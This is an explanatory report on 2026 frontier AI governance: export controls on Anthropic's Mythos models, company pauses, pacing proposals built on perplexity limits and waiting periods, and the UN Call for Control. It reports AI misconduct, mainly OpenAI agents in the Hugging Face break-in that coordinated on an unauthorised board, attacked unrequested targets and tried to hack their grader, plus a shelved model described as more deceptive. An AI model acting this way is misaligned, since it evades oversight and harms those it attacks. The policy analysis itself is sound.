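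Macron expected progress within weeks, but the meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Anthropic at first restored the model only to American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

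The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In early July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos and using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

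Even Britain, which had tested Mythos Preview in April, was temporarily denied access to a later model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. An official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Washington reversed the request within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

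Anthropic has since widened access through its own programmes. In October it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access. The page for the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the model to vetted organisations and lists no country restrictions. The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. For a small state, getting permission is now probably harder than paying the fee.

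### Controlling the chips as well

The United States also restricts the computing power that others need to build such models. Guidance from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, already required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, even through their foreign branches. But a Chinese developer could still rent Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre abroad and use them over the internet.

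A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The owner of a data centre in a third country may therefore have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. Anthropic had asked for such limits in its paper on competition with China, *2028*.

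Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Licences could soften the effect, as could China's own chips, which RUSI describes as catching up.

The rule also matters to countries it doesn't name. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push developing countries towards open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. If a developer released a model once a year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and countries that rely on these models would fall further behind. They would also have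 longer to prepare before anyone could download a model with Mythos's abilities and remove its safeguards.

### Does restriction protect the countries it excludes?

Restricting a model makes most sense if the model would help attackers more than defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. On an index that combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

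Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a code library already checked with other AI tools.

This evidence favours restriction, because an attacker without Mythos lacks its most distinctive skill, while a defender can do much of the searching with other models. It also suggests that money may have given Glasswing's partners as much of an advantage over everyone else as access to Mythos did. A government without access could start by paying for searches with public models and for engineers to repair the flaws found. Anthropic considers checking and repairing flaws the main bottleneck.

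Mythos does raise fewer false alarms, which helps experts concentrate on real risks, as Anthony Grieco of the technology company Cisco noted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). This matters especially to countries with few engineers. An agency that can check 100 reports a month would find 80 real flaws if 20 reports were false, but only 40 if 60 were false. Unlike a large bank, a ministry in a small state often can't hire more people to check reports.

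Whether exclusion harms a country also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers would have got it on the same day as banks in Barbados. Under Glasswing, both had to wait while partners repaired operating systems and browsers that those banks use. Barbados is probably safer than it would have been after an open release, provided its banks install the updates. But it is less safe than if its own defenders had been given early access too, because Glasswing's partners have little reason to look for flaws in software that only Barbados uses.

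Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per organisation, but few countries have that many people. A small state's tax system or power grid would not qualify by that measure, however badly an attack would hurt the people who depend on it.

The protection is also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Restricting access also works only if nobody with access is an attacker. A government on poor terms with Washington may fear American use of the model more than criminal use, and limiting access to a few users won't reassure it.

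Adding users makes theft and misuse more likely, so equal access for everyone would defeat the purpose of restricting access. It is more useful to ask, as RUSI does, who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and how those left out can appeal. Some help would not require sharing a model. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before the US imposes such restrictions again, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

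## Company safety promises and slowdowns under competition

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within weeks OpenAI was offering Europe a model of its own. A developer that is careful alone can lose customers, and perhaps its place in the race, without making the world much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety promises with this problem in mind, but they still slowed down several times in 2026, mostly for a few weeks.

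### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. If it did adjust its requirements, the company said it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't add much to the overall danger, and stay stricter than the rival.

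This reasoning is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a nerve agent from a competitor's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model protects few people. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrollable system doesn't make OpenAI's safer, and two such systems are probably worse than one. The condition that OpenAI stay stricter than its rival also helps less than it seems to. If every developer had the same clause and stayed only slightly stricter than the least careful one, a single reckless release could lower standards across the industry.

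In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

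A promise that depends on what rivals do can be reasonable. In the repeated version of RAND's game, restraint lasts because each country expects the other to speed up if it does. But both players in that game know how to keep the other careful, whereas neither company tied its promise to an agreement that a rival could join. Anthropic's condition about leading the race is also weak when several developers are close together, because each can sincerely believe that another is ahead, and then nobody has promised to slow down.

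### What a slower company stands to lose

OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, so it needs investors who believe it will grow. Anthropic is under less financial pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it had made a profit two quarters in a row, but also that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

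A slowdown would affect more than the two companies. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a 20% fall in those shares would lower the whole market by about 8%. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, while Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

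*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American developers lost six weeks together, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China. A single company with a three-month lead over its American rivals would use up nearly half of it by losing six weeks alone. On these figures, the American companies' closest competitors are one another, though their leaders talk a great deal about China. A single government could bind all of these companies by law.

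### The employees' statement

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. In July employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It has been signed by 1,386 people, including Amodei, Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shane Legg (a co-founder of Google DeepMind) and Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist of Meta AI).

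The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because these tools do not yet exist and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and a company loses nothing by asking for the ability to slow down later, provided everyone else does too. The statement was therefore less of a revolt than the number of signatures might suggest.

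The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Abraham and colleagues had named a lack of common knowledge as one reason countries would keep accelerating. After July, a senior researcher at OpenAI could no longer assume that people at Anthropic or Meta were unconcerned, although nobody could learn from the statement what officials in Beijing thought. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, was more wary. He warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

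### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. His two reasons were the speed-up he attributed to recursive self-improvement and the break-in at Hugging Face. He described the OpenAI agents involved as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading its performance. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

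He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers would have little use for the extra time. The models of that year couldn't plan, deceive or attack computers well enough for anyone to study those dangers. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks extra time would be more useful now.

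His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
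3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. It could do so because admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to train its models more slowly. The second step would require developers to start giving something up, and Amodei wants government help with it because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, and an agreement to build AI more slowly could look like an agreement of that kind.

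Starting with evaluators makes sense if the main obstacle is mistrust. In the game models, a developer can safely hold back once it knows that its rival is holding back, and an evaluator working inside both companies could tell each what the other is doing. But by December the companies had not agreed on any limits for evaluators to report on.

Support came quickly. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. Musk also responded favourably. A Google scientist commenting on the employees' statement noted that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Later that month Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. These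 endorsements made it easier to discuss a slowdown, but none required a company to delay training a model.

### OpenAI stops and starts

Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

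In another pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also began to require a safety case (a written argument from evidence that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff and then to the public.

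On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

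OpenAI held back a product because of its test results, even though it was losing money and facing a strong competitor. That is better evidence of caution than any of the statements. But the company gave up little, since customers waited only about a month for a replacement. Shelving a product also doesn't by itself slow recursive self-improvement, because a model that customers can't use may still help the company's researchers build the next one.

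OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company cites this to argue for shared rules, so that cautious developers aren't left behind. Its pauses followed breaches that it had to investigate anyway, and stopping is much harder for a company when nothing has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's six weeks

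On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

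The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and he thought the delay shouldn't be judged on its own.

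Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic delayed a model unilaterally, though neither the original promise nor any law required it to. So a company's written policy is an unreliable guide to its behaviour, and here Anthropic was more cautious than its critics had reason to expect. But its board could reverse a voluntary delay just as freely after poor quarterly results, and so could another company's board.

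Amodei's proposed remedy is a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company, and let the government block a dangerous model from being released or used inside the company. The law would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Unlike a voluntary promise by Anthropic, such a law would apply equally to its American competitors.

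### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that no developer exceed a limit until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

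In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh as an objection to the principle, because a speed limit still applies even if an authority can later raise it. It is fairer as a criticism of the published proposal. Altman and Brockman did not specify a first limit, and Constantin notes that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

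They did suggest a way to measure progress. Pachocki had proposed it a week or so earlier, and it is called perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

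Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities arise mainly when models get better at this kind of prediction. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further "transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit by current methods and more likely to notice when someone is testing them. He therefore thinks developers should agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

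He published OpenAI's measurements with the proposal, although they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for this and quotes a comment from a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commenter doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using the same chips more efficiently. Perplexity captures at least part of that improvement, which a limit on compute would miss.

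### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he doesn't think loss alone is enough to base a limit on. Loss is measured after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

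*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures he uses. The scores below rate older OpenAI models on Anthropic's own measure of overall ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

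Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to cheat. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. If a rule restrained only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of artificial environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time they gained to find better ways to train, so progress might jump once the limit rose.

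A more basic problem is that different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one-in-16 chance of coming next. A model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 16 there, while one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one in four, has a perplexity of 4, although it has predicted the word no better. If both companies were held to the same limit on perplexity per token, Anthropic would appear to be much closer to it than OpenAI. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

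Both companies have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. OpenAI proposed a measure that, used carelessly, would constrain its main competitor first, and Anthropic objected to it. They disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep loss and add a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. It is harder to decide who would take the measurements. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can measure its models' loss or effect on research only if the company gives them access. Limits based on those measurements would therefore depend on Amodei's evaluators or something like them.

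### How much time the slowdowns gain

METR has tried to measure the speed-up that worries both companies. Using internal data, it estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times, and that it guessed AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Other governments therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust.

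If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its pace and still advance as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, when AI was already progressing quickly. At twice the old speed, a six-week delay would postpone as much progress as Anthropic used to make in 12 weeks, or in about eight or 18 weeks at METR's lower and upper figures.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, calculated from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. That puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid progress. They all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

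*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities if research carried on as usual. The median estimate is two to three days. About 94% of the delay is lost because researchers keep working with the models they already have, and whatever they discover can go into the postponed run. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low, but he doesn't suggest that the true figure is close to six weeks.

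A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and directly interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimated its effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
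|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The later milestones are delayed more because each model arrives a little later and then helps to build the next one. But Gould and Bostock note that researchers can keep using the best model already available, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, since in these results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

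All of these figures are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland's figures also assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Both sets of results come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The model's builders also expect AI to take over research quickly. If progress instead still depends mainly on training larger models, postponing a large training run would probably matter more than they calculate, and waiting periods less.

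Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Six weeks of good security work could be valuable even if superintelligence arrived on the same date, particularly if it stopped a less careful group from stealing the model. But on this estimate, the delay is close to worthless for giving the rest of the world time to prepare, because a government could hardly hire an AI specialist in two or three days, let alone set up a testing agency.

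Lifland concludes that one company, or even one country, can't slow down enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause and appears to think good choices at home could achieve most of what is needed.

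### Should the leading company set the pace?

Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they hinder the company. Anthropic wants the law to require tests and audits that it already carries out, which would cost its competitors more. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives some support to the charge that it weakens its commitments under pressure.

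Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working alongside its staff for a fifth of that salary, would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and one whom the industry's own funders paid as well as its engineers would hardly be an outsider. Banks have supervisors on the premises because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without such a requirement and the threat of fines, Karpf expects something closer to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud. Amodei's November proposal for a law meets part of this objection, but it would still matter a great deal who chose and paid the evaluators.

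Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which the company adopts good practices and competitors copy them. He says this happens partly through recruitment. When people tell a rival that they turned it down because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, the rival soon becomes interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that competitors also copy the race to superintelligence, which isn't worth it if the practices aren't good enough. Amodei admits that the strategy still works to some extent when Anthropic is behind. If a company can set an example from second place, its wish to be safe doesn't explain why it has to be first.

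The defence of Anthropic is that someone has to go first. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in support of the employees' statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and if everyone waits for an agreement there may never be one. Amodei's evidence for his recruitment effect is his own experience, which is hard for others to check. The exchange of loss curves is firmer evidence. OpenAI went first, publishing its figures at some disadvantage to itself, and Anthropic published its own within about two weeks. So a small unilateral step can lead a rival to respond, at least when it involves information.

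A slowdown that makes developers wait before using each new model tends to preserve the leader's position, while one that stops them at a fixed level of ability takes it away. If one developer is three months ahead of another and both have to wait 60 days before using each new model for research, the follower stays roughly three months behind. If both instead have to stop at a fixed level of ability, and it takes six months after the leader gets there to develop a way of monitoring such models, the follower catches up halfway through the wait and they continue side by side. A fixed limit also gives developers less reason to hurry, since the first company to reach it would only have to wait longer.

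This gives some reason to take OpenAI's proposal seriously despite the flaws in its yardstick, and to ask Anthropic to support a fixed limit as well as a waiting period. It also makes the choice of limit very important, because the companies could race for years towards a limit set far above their current models. If the developers alone judge when they have met the conditions for passing it, each will want to judge generously. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants democratic governments to help set the pace, but since the leading Western developers are all American, Washington has most of the legal power to enforce a limit on them.

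## The Finnish-Norwegian call for control and the Paris declaration

Governments with no legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic can still make joint requests of them. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the annual debate of the United Nations General Assembly, Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with 20 other signatories. Seven weeks later, a smaller group of governments signed a longer declaration in Paris, this time alongside some of the companies.

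### What the Call asks for

In the one-page Call, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories write that capable AI systems have recently bypassed safeguards during testing and entered real-world systems without permission. They make one request each to companies, governments and the members of the United Nations.

The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word for a request, because a company whose own protocol requires testing can rewrite that protocol, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Each signatory could make testing compulsory in its own market, as the European Union has partly done, but the Call contains no promise to do so.

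"Pre-deployment" is also a weak point, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) summarises the findings of two research groups that investigated it, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately joined an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the program scoring their tests worked. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A developer could do everything the Call asks and still have an accident like this one during the required tests.

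The second request is for governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". Common standards matter most to small countries. Suppose 26 governments each want two weeks to test a new model. If they take turns, the last one finishes after a year, while a single test that they all trust takes two weeks. No developer would wait a year for a country as small as Iceland, so without a shared test Iceland would have to either accept the model without testing it or go without the model.

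The third request is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. The signatories ask United Nations members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. The institution would have no power to stop a developer, but a meeting could still be useful, because in RAND's model restraint depends on each side knowing that the other sees the danger too. Someone would first have to choose the levels and measure whether AI had passed them.

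The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but these two goals can conflict. If the signatories required 30 days of testing before a model went on sale and the United States did not, Americans would get every new model a month earlier. A test that found a real danger might also lead to restricted access, as happened with Mythos Preview. Governments could ease the problem by giving excluded countries early warnings and repaired software, but the Call contains no rule for cases in which safety and equal access conflict.

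### What it leaves out

The Call includes no pause, no limits on capability or computing power, and no penalties. In an essay the same month, Amodei, who heads one of the companies, proposed limits on how fast companies could advance without checks, so the governments asked for less restraint than he did.

A stricter text might have included the measures Anthony Aguirre (2026) calls for in *Statement*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the speeches in New York but wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm (with criminal liability for executives), halt work on recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

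Most countries couldn't enforce most of that list. Iceland, for example, can't enforce a licensing rule on a training run in California. Any state can close its own market, but a small one would lose access to the product while barely affecting the developer.

A stricter Call would probably also have had fewer signatures. Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates all want their own AI industries, and a halt to recursive self-improvement would apply to them too. The mild wording let them sign alongside Kenya and Moldova. Agreeing to explore an institution brings the 20 governments only a little closer to having one, so whether the milder wording was worth it depends on what they do next.

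### Who signed

There were 22 signatures at launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the signatures represented 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the same total. Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe and two, Kenya and South Africa, are in Africa. None is in Latin America or South Asia.

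More countries joined within days. On 22 September Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. France joined on the 23rd, and by the 25th Norway's updated list had 26 countries, about one in seven UN members. Perspektif points out that von der Leyen's signature doesn't commit the European Union's members individually, and that Italy and Poland had not signed. The United Kingdom had not signed either, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20.

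The United States and China did not sign either. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023, in which countries recognised that they needed to work together on the risks of advanced models. Signatories had to agree to much less then, and the political climate has since changed, so it's hard to tell how much of their absence is due to the wording.

Countries could sign the Call and still support AI. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote the next day that AI "holds tremendous promise" but must always remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Türkiye wanted to go further than the Call. Its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the General Assembly for a United Nations convention on AI, which would bind the countries that ratified it.

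### What developing countries wanted

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements to the General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Those governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, but most want a larger share of it.

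Pakistan took the position closest to the Call's. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Mythos was a recent example. Anthropic had offered it to organisations in India, Pakistan's main rival, but in no other developing country that the press named. Dar's objection applies more strongly to licences that Washington issues than to a ceiling on capability, which would leave Pakistan free to catch up.

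Nigeria was more hostile to talk of danger. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He acknowledged that AI could help people wage war but expected it to transform healthcare, schools and farming.

The Democratic Republic of Congo concentrated on its place in the industry. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported that its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to these countries receiving rules that they had too little part in writing. Mia Mottley similarly demanded that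 every state should have had the chance to shape the rules. The Call falls short of that standard, since two Nordic governments launched it and then invited others to endorse it.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. Mottley wants a developer to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Argentina's position was the furthest from hers. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate AI in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that work with AI agents. If enough countries make the same offer, companies can base their agents where they won't have to pay for the damage, and governments will have their own race to the bottom as they compete to attract them.

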